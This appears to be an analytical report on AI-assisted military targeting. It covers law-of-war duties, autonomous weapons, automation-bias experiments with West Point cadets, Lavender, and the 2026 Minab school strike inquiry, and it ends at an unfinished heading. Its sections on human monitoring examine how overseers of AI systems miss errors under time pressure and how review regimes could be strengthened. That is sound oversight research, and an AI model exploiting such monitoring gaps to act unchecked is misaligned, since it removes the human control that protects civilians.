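The Pentagon holds in the Manual that these duties fall on people, such as the officer who launches a munition, and not on weapons. It also holds that no rule bans autonomy as such. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks, adds that nobody has to program a machine to judge whether a target is a military objective. For example, a munition searching an empty coast doesn't need to recognise clinics if its commander has made sure there are none. Lyngaas likewise found no explicit legal limit on where in the kill chain commanders may use AI.

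The ICRC agrees that the duties fall on people, but concludes that people can't fulfil them when using some weapons. If users can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon will strike, they can't direct it at a specific target, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". In the ICRC's view, such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. It considers this likely for weapons whose machine learning changes their behaviour after launch, including some complex swarms.

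The ICRC also sees a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic use of autonomous weapons against people. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. By contrast, a radar remains a military object whatever its crew are doing.

The ICRC also wants a new treaty, and some of its proposed rules go beyond what existing law clearly requires. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. This would rule out sending an autonomous munition after the radar beside the clinic, which existing law allows if the commander has first properly judged that the strike would be lawful. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026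 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general renewed their call for binding rules.

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States replied that existing law provides the framework. It has also co-sponsored draft articles that set out prohibitions based on that law, so it accepts that some autonomous weapons would be illegal. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* by Schmitt (2013) separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons but can't justify a blanket ban.

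The ICRC is most convincing when it argues that commanders must be able to predict a weapon's effects. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit can't say that she aimed it at a radar. The ICRC's demand for explanation is harder to defend, because few commanders could explain how a missile's seeker works, and they rely on test results instead. If realistic tests showed that a munition attacked only radars, a commander could predict its effects without understanding its neural network. But she would need to know when those results stop applying, for example in snow or against decoys.

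### What is reasonable when the information comes from a machine?

A strike that kills civilians by mistake isn't automatically illegal. Courts judge it by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators discover later. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a UN tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected while "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander therefore can't defend a strike on a clinic by pointing to an AI system's recommendation if a map showing the clinic was readily available.

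Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, applied the test to AI when he discussed the strike on the school in Minab. He told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI system and its output. The answer would depend on how well the software had performed in similar conditions, what other evidence there was, and how bad a mistake would be. For example, the software's label on a truck needs more checking if the truck is beside a clinic than if it is in an empty desert.

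An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a scenario in which an allied system recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a list of questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

The score is of limited help to the commander. Even if 94% of recommendations with that score are right, 6% are wrong. At 340 strikes a day, roughly the US average in the Iran war, about 20 targets a day would be wrong if every strike relied on such a score and nobody caught the errors. This isn't an estimate of real errors, but it shows why the test is harder for senior commanders. The general who set up the process can foresee those 20 mistakes, while the officer approving a single strike sees only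 a target that is probably valid.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that users never base a legal assessment on an AI output alone, but check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. It also recommends that armed forces deliberately slow down at certain points to leave time for thought. This is a sensible reading of the duty to verify, though the law doesn't specify how many sources to check or how long to take.

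#### Who caused the shortage of time?

The people approving a strike may have only ninety seconds to check the target. If the radar is guiding a missile towards an aircraft, the crew could be killed during a longer check. The Pentagon stresses in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* that the law doesn't prevent timely decisions.

But a headquarters may also have only 90 seconds per target because it has chosen to strike 40 in an hour. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that attackers can't use time pressure of their own making to excuse missed precautions. That argument is persuasive when waiting would do little military harm. It is less clear when a faster campaign would bring a real military advantage, because whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on military considerations. Even then, staff could often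 have checked the surroundings of a known radar days earlier.

Better software may also make the law more demanding. In *Testing the Limits*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris, Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, argue that a military must take the extra precautions that its technology makes feasible. They cite two tools that the Pentagon says it has developed for Maven, a "civilian environment layer" and an AI assistant. The Pentagon reported that these tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. It is hard to argue that checking for a clinic wasn't feasible if a targeting officer could have found it on a map in seconds.

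*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI will make this area of law more mechanical and objective. Records from the software could show an investigator what was on the screen and for how long. They could also lead a court to treat a high score as proof of reasonableness, even if the score doesn't account for the people in the clinic.

### What changes if a person monitors instead of approving?

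Replacing approval with monitoring isn't illegal in itself, but it changes when someone has to make the legal judgment. If AI only opens target folders or redirects cameras, there is no attack yet, and the officer who later orders the strike has the same duties as before. If AI nominates targets unless someone objects, that officer still has to verify them as far as feasible, because a busy colleague's failure to object doesn't show that anyone checked for a clinic.

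The change is greatest if AI starts the attack. Attackers must judge proportionality before they launch, and they must cancel the attack if the facts turn out differently. An officer who approves a strike on a particular radar makes both judgments about a known place and time, but someone who uses a munition that picks its own target doesn't yet know which radar it will hit, or when.

According to the ICRC, each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it, after which it can select and engage targets without a person. The user must therefore judge every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the law on landmines offers a precedent for the ICRC's view. Under Amended Protocol II, which binds the United States, several of the duties apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone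 steps on it.

On this view, the person monitoring the system can't make the whole judgment. An operator with 30 seconds and an abort button may notice an ambulance, but can't work out how valuable the radar is to the enemy or who is in the clinic. Whoever switched on the system, or set the rules under which it launches, has to have considered those questions beforehand. If the revised doctrine allows AI to start attacks, the first legal question is who that person is.

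The ICRC points out that a software update or a change in military doctrine can be enough to turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

#### Judging a whole class of targets

The United States accepts that people can make some of these judgments in advance. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, engaging targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. The ICRC doesn't rule this out either, provided strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

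An advance judgment works if every strike within the limits would be lawful, not just the average one. A commander who sends a munition to search ten square kilometres of empty coast meets that standard. If the area contains one clinic, the munition may still be very unlikely to strike beside it, but the commander has to consider that strike too, and it might be excessive.

She could exclude the area within 200 metres of the clinic, which is about 0.13 square kilometres, or just over 1% of the search area. A person would then decide individually whether to strike any radar inside that circle. Excluding one clinic at a known location removes little of the search area, but in a city such circles would overlap and cover almost all of it.

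Attackers also can't always use the gain from one strike to justify the harm from another. The United States and several allies hold that they may weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, and gives the example of a group of loitering munitions sent against radars as part of an attack on a coastal air-defence system. Destroying each radar then brings a greater military advantage than it would alone, because it helps to open the whole coast. Without that connection, the attacker must justify each strike separately.

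#### When does the judgment expire?

A judgment lasts as long as the facts behind it can reasonably be expected to hold, and the law sets no fixed time limit. The judgment that six people are in the clinic expires when the clinic opens in the morning, or sooner if fighting nearby brings in the wounded. The estimate of military advantage can also expire, because destroying the radar may no longer justify the same risk once the bombers have returned home.

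The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), a forum for states at the UN, recorded a view that human judgment must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful. That rule suits a village, but on an uninhabited island a judgment could stay valid for a day. The ICRC says the risk of an outdated judgment grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of events. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intended, but the commander's judgment can become outdated within those limits if, for example, a clinic in the area fills with patients.

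The duty to cancel a strike also continues, and monitoring can help meet it. If two weapons would work equally well but an operator can recall only one, the law may require commanders to choose that one. An abort button alone doesn't satisfy the duty, because someone must also have the information to know when to press it.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Suppose a munition in automatic mode mistakes the clinic's rooftop antenna for the radar and kills six people. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, a rule the United States has accepted by treaty since the early twentieth century. State responsibility can lead to compensation, but it doesn't punish anyone.

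Individual guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. An operator who saw the red cross on the roof and let the attack continue could be guilty, but one who had four seconds and a blank video feed probably isn't. US military law also punishes neglect of duty, which could cover an officer who never looked at the screen.

The argument that AI opens an *accountability gap* is based on cases in which nobody is clearly guilty. If a strike hits a clinic, for example, the engineers may never have intended it, the operator may have trusted a system that had passed its tests, and the commander may have followed procedure. Human Rights Watch adds that opaque software, commercial licensing and military secrecy make it harder for victims to find out what happened and obtain redress.

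The usual reply to concerns about a gap in accountability is that command responsibility fills it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and the matching customary rule, commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates, and they can be guilty if they knew or should have known about violations and did nothing.

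Command responsibility in the strict sense depends on a subordinate's crime, and a munition can't commit one. If the operator acted reasonably, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. But a commander is also directly responsible for her own orders. If she activated the munition near a clinic knowing that it mixed up antennas, a prosecutor could charge her with launching an unlawful attack even if the operator committed no crime.

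A gap in criminal responsibility remains when a strike kills people through a reasonable mistake and nobody was reckless. The gap existed before AI, because a pilot who relies on a faulty map may not be guilty either. AI could widen it by spreading a decision across many people and programs and by making the faulty step hard to find. Governments at the 2019 UN talks disagreed on whether autonomy could create such a gap.

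Better records would help in either case. The article in The Cove proposes that after each AI-derived strike, the unit record which model it used, the confidence score and how people verified the target. The US military has not always had such records, and without them a prosecutor would struggle to show what a commander should have known about the software's errors.

### Legal review and the testing of models

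Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon conducts these reviews under its own policy. The reviewing lawyer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a review can establish that a munition is able to distinguish radars from trucks, but not that a strike beside a particular clinic will be lawful.

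AI is harder to review because it can change after the review. The ICRC calls for a new review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. It also wants states to review decision-support systems that are part of the process of using weapons, including how people interact with those systems. Under that approach, lawyers would have had to review Maven, then review it again when the Pentagon introduced Grok. It isn't publicly known whether they did either review.

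Shoker and Dorsey argue that the tests behind such reviews are inadequate. AI companies mostly set their own safety standards for language models, and they don't test for compliance with the law of war when deciding whether a model is ready for sale. Even a good score on a fixed set of questions would be weak evidence of how well a tired officer would check thousands of recommendations. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want states to test the model together with its data, screen, staff and time pressure, and to prove before deployment that the whole system can operate within the law.

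No test can certify that a model complies with proportionality, because proportionality is a judgment about values as well as facts. But states could test much of what that judgment depends on. Testers could give targeting teams 200 realistic folders, hide a clinic near the target in 20 of them, and compare how many clinics the teams find with and without the software, first with 90 seconds per folder and then with ten minutes. If teams missed more clinics with the software under either time limit, commanders would have good reason not to rely on it when working that fast.

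The Pentagon may run classified tests of this kind, but Shoker and Dorsey say its capacity for oversight is shrinking. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025, and Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. That would prevent harm from untested software, but it could also take away tools that help staff identify civilian sites such as clinics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not call for a moratorium on decision-support systems, because it thinks careful use could reduce the risks to civilians. It would restrict them to tasks and settings for which armed forces have specifically tested them, and the tests should cover how likely users are to trust a wrong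 answer.

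## Can a person monitoring an AI system catch its mistakes in time?

Trained people can catch many of an AI system's mistakes if they have time to examine the evidence themselves. They do worse when they are rushed and when the system is nearly always right.

The main danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer who approves a strike on a weather station because software labelled it a radar makes an *error of commission*. In an *error of omission*, the officer does nothing because the software gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject good advice because it came from a machine.

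### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to look at it. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

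Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people more trusting than none. About half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on the AI rather than the harm it did.

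The later experiment is more useful because it tested future officers and measured mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The 95% confidence intervals, 4% to 12% and 15% to 21%, don't overlap. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

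This is the best available evidence that human oversight can work. The cadets had only seconds to look, but wrong advice still rarely changed their minds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than blind trust. That figure is probably too high. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 520 easier rounds with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who rightly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The same problem could make the 8% figure too low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake had no right answer to give up.

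The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. West Point also selects its students. Its training may have helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the other differences between cadets and other young people.

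### How close is this to monitoring a real system?

People have plenty of reason to doubt an AI that is wrong half the time, but no one would use targeting software unless it were far more reliable. That reliability makes the monitor's job harder in one respect, because an officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

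The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. The Maven Smart System has usually drawn a box around an object and labelled it before the analyst looks.

The largest gap is errors of omission, which the experiment couldn't measure. The cadets had to confirm or change their answer after each piece of advice, but someone monitoring an AI that starts actions may not be asked to make such a choice. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A monitor who fails to stop a bad strike may therefore feel less responsible than an officer who approved one, though nobody seems to have tested this with military staff.

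A survey that took a median of 12 minutes can't reproduce the conditions of a night shift in a headquarters. A captain may hesitate to reject a target that a general wants, even if the captain clearly sees the problem. Shoker and Dorsey warn of deskilling, in which people who rely on software gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves. Language models pose an additional risk because developers tune many of them to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

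### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet in separate accidents, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the causes included failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The errors began with automated aids, and the units' habit of relying on the automated settings helped turn those errors into shootdowns.

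A human check existed in principle, but it failed. To override a wrong classification, operators need separate information that contradicts it, and they need it before the missile launches. They also have to accept the risk of being wrong, because a crew that holds fire may die if the object really is an incoming missile.

Better training and a second source of information might have prevented these deaths, so they don't prove that supervision always fails. But newer software may be harder to supervise. ARI points out that machine-learning systems are "trained, not programmed" and that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those in their training data. An operator can learn that an older system confuses two kinds of radar track, but may not know in advance what will confuse a neural network.

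### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said its systems are tools for analysts and that analysts must examine each target independently.

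Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim that operators had only seconds. In a footnote citing later Washington Post reporting, they call it "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

That explanation places the problem at a higher level of command. If commanders decide that a certain score is enough for a strike, an officer who approves names quickly is following instructions, and training that officer to resist automation bias would change little. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

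If +972's account is right, what officers checked was as much of a problem as how little time they spent. Lavender's most serious possible error was to mark a civilian man as a militant, and confirming that the person was a man could not reveal this, however long the check took.

### What happens when five times as many targets arrive?

This example assumes that 20 reviewers are always on duty, which gives 28,800 minutes of reviewing time a day. It compares workloads of 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day, Maven's reported capacity before and after it increased. The error rate and catch rates are invented.

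| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each target | 28.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Wrong nominations (2%) | 20 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 70% | 50% |
| Undetected errors | 6 | 50 |

The number of targets rises fivefold, but undetected errors rise more than eightfold. If reviewers still caught 70% of errors at the faster pace, they would miss 30. The larger number of targets therefore accounts for 24 of the 44 extra undetected errors, and hurried reviewing for the other 20.

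Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. With 100 on duty, each target would again get 28.8 minutes of review, but 30 errors a day would still get through. To return to six errors a day without adding staff, the military would need reviewers who catch 94% of errors in under six minutes per target, or software that is wrong about 0.24% of the time instead of 2%.

The example assumes that reviewers never take a break or reject a valid target by mistake, and that all targets take equally long to review. It also leaves out later checks by lawyers and aircrews, which might catch some of the remaining errors. But it assumes that the software's error rate stays the same as its output grows, which is optimistic if the extra nominations come from weaker evidence.

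An undetected error leads to a wrong strike only if forces strike that target. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the Iran war. If they had picked those at random from the approved list in the example, about three strikes a day would have hit a wrong target at the faster pace and about two at the slower one. The faster pace would still be worse, but the difference would be much smaller than the one between 6 and 50.

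Just Security questions how much scrutiny was possible on the first day of that war, given the number of targets. But staff could have checked fixed sites such as air bases months earlier, so the number alone isn't enough to judge this. The concern is stronger for targets found during the fighting and for old entries that nobody had rechecked.

### The testimony of 16 September 2026

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

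*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so their concern was not checked against an official account of how long reviews take.

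The concern is still valid. In the workload example, a person approves every target at both speeds, so the two cases would count as equally safe under a rule requiring human approval.

Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* takes the opposite view, arguing that humans remain in the loop because analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and commanders make the final decision. It cites the Army's targeting manual, which makes commanders the final approval authority. It describes the procedure fairly, and several checks are better than one, but it doesn't establish how many errors each check catches or whether the lawyer and the commander have any information that didn't come through the same software.

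### How could the military improve the review?

One proposal is to hide the model's confidence score, and preferably its label, until the analyst has made a judgment. The software would show the analyst a hilltop and display "early-warning radar, 94%" only after the analyst had said what was there. The military would keep the main benefit of automated search, because the software would still select the locations for analysts to examine.

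Both aircraft experiments used this order, and the cadets did well. But neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much the order helped. Kahn and colleagues cite broader research in which the most effective designs made users think critically about the output and verify it independently.

The cadets' results also suggest a reason to hide the score. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were a reliable guide to accuracy. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. A high score from a poor model could mislead an analyst in the same way.

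#### Written reasons and separate approvers

Analysts could also be required to write a reason for each approval, such as "signal matches Monday's, no people visible at 14:10". It is harder to write a reason than to click "accept" without looking at the evidence, and the written reasons give investigators a record. The evidence that this would help is indirect and comes from the same research on critical thinking. One minute of writing would also take up about a sixth of a 5.8-minute review. Tired staff may paste in the same sentence every time.

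The software shouldn't write the reason on behalf of the person monitoring it. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

In US targeting, one person normally finds a target and another approves it. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, 25 of the 100 errors in the example get through instead of 50. But if both start from the same AI label, they will probably miss many of the same errors. Splitting the 20 reviewers into two groups to add a second review would also leave each group 2.9 minutes per target, so they might catch fewer errors.

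A second source of evidence may therefore help more than a second person checking the same screen. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. For example, a linguist's translation of an intercepted radio message could expose an image classifier's mistake. The rule would become harder to apply as AI spreads, because software may have translated the message too.

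#### Time limits

A minimum review time would stop an analyst from approving a target after four seconds, but it couldn't make the analyst pay attention for the rest of that time. Limiting each reviewer's workload would probably do more. In the example, a limit of about two targets an hour would restore the slower pace and leave some 4,000 nominations waiting every day. Commanders would then have to decide openly which targets deserve a review, and would need an exception for urgent cases.

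#### Training

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to receive training. Knowledge of AI had no significant effect after they adjusted for other differences. In the earlier survey, people with some knowledge relied on AI more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course might make the bias worse. A better course would have officers practise on realistic cases with planted errors, and would measure how many they catch.

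#### Fixed points for human decisions

Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, wants doctrine to specify the points at which a human must intervene. He would keep people responsible for judging military necessity, proportionality and compliance with the rules of engagement. The revised doctrine's reported phrase about "human monitoring" is vague, and specifying these points would tell officers which steps can't go ahead without a human decision.

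Crifasi also rejects methods whose results can't be explained, because commanders must answer for the legality of a strike. A strict application of this rule could exclude the neural networks that recognise objects in images, which are some of the most useful software the military has. It would be more practical to let these networks search for targets but require other evidence before a strike.

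### Would people do better without AI?

People make serious targeting errors on their own. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. If the crew had trusted the system, the passengers would have survived.

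The fair comparison is therefore between people with AI and people without it, given the same evidence and time. In older figures for Maven, people identified tanks correctly more often than the software did. But a person using the software may do better than either does alone. Among participants in the nine-country survey who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were more likely to use its advice accurately, with the share rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

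AI can also help with the checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that suggests additional data for civilian-harm checks, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects the suggestions. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian deaths, told the magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record, though she wants people to remain accountable. A second search by software could reduce omissions, such as a missed clinic, even if it produced some false alarms.

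The other argument is that AI saves time that staff can spend on difficult cases. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Stanley told Congress that Maven's engineers worked alongside military users to build tools that "amplify human judgment".

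The time saving could be large. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 daily targets in the example are routine, such as radars on uninhabited hills, and software gathers the evidence well enough that each needs only two minutes of review. The 20 reviewers would then have 20.8 minutes for each of the 1,000 difficult cases, nearly as long as at the slower pace. This works only if the software sorts the cases correctly, because a radar next to a clinic would also get only two minutes if it were classed as routine.

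Commanders would also have to spend the time AI saves on checking, but their public statements emphasise speed. In a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Cooper said AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* warns that errors become harder to detect as connected systems run faster.

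## What does the Minab school strike show about AI-assisted targeting?

The strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab shows that human approval can fail when the people approving a target rely on the same outdated record as the software. It is weaker evidence about AI itself. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and most accounts of the causes come from unnamed officials.

### What happened on 28 February 2026

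The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. When the United States and Israel began attacking Iran that morning, the school closed early and staff phoned parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there. One mother got the call at 11:08 and sent her husband, who reached the school at 11:20, just as a missile struck. He and their nine-year-old daughter died.

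Airwars (2026) assembled this account from dozens of sources, and the witnesses' times differ by a few minutes. A teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers said the first missile hit the school steps around 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile struck the prayer room, where staff had taken pupils for protection.

Airwars counts at least two missiles that hit the school, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. The number was still unresolved in July, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction of the attack. Other missiles hit the compound next door. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website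 and yearslong online presence*.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The photographs of the fragments came from a social media account, so they would be weak proof alone. But the investigative group Bellingcat also located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the IRGC compound while smoke was already rising near the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", though he didn't accept responsibility.

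The school building had once been part of the base. A wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and playground markings. Reuters also found a school website with dozens of photographs of the children, and an entry for the school in a local business listing.

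Cooper has said the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The neighbouring compound may have been such a base, but by 2026 the wall had separated the school from it for about ten years.

### Why do the death counts differ?

The best-supported death toll is about 157, including 123 children. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, and the children among them were all 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same totals.

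Many reports give the death toll as 168, the figure Iranian state media published within days of the strike. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited "a reported 168" in March (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County cut the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

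The main reason for the change was probably the condition of the bodies, since it is easy to count one person twice when explosions scatter remains. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said investigators could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, and many identifications needed DNA tests. A seven-year-old boy was still missing after the tests.

Airwars looked for independent confirmation of each name on the prosecutor's list because he is a government official. It left two children out of its minimum count because it found them in only one source, and it keeps 168 as its upper limit.

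Other totals are less reliable. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials have put the total at more than 175. CNN attributed a count of "168 children and 14 adults" to Iranian state media, but 168 is probably the total rather than the number of children.

### What have the inquiries found?

Reuters reported on 5 March that US military investigators already thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported a preliminary finding that US forces were responsible. Officers at Central Command had reportedly set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

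The Pentagon then gave the case to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April that Central Command has held since. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence. His three sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" its interviews with the service members involved, although commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

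A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the delay after April came from failures that went back years and involved several layers. That could explain why the report is late, but not why so few officers could read the interviews. One of Cohen's sources blamed "damage control": in 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

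In June Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

#### The UN mission

On 17 September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at the school. Its findings aren't legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected them, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

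Press accounts differ on which crime the mission named. The Associated Press quotes a UN statement about "launching indiscriminate attacks", meaning attacks not properly directed at a military target. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, quotes nearly the same words from the mission. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", a different offence. The mission may have used both phrases.

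The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so neither a stray missile nor blast from the compound destroyed it. Those who chose the target may not have known it was a school. The finding is consistent with reports that the target record was outdated, because a Tomahawk can accurately hit a building that was targeted by mistake. If so, the mistake was made before the launch, during target development.

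#### Bloomberg's account and the missing report

In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account so far, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter that campaigns against Trump. The headline goes too far, because the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

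Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 October when the Pentagon would release its report. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, after the elections.

### Which causes are best supported?

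#### Old intelligence

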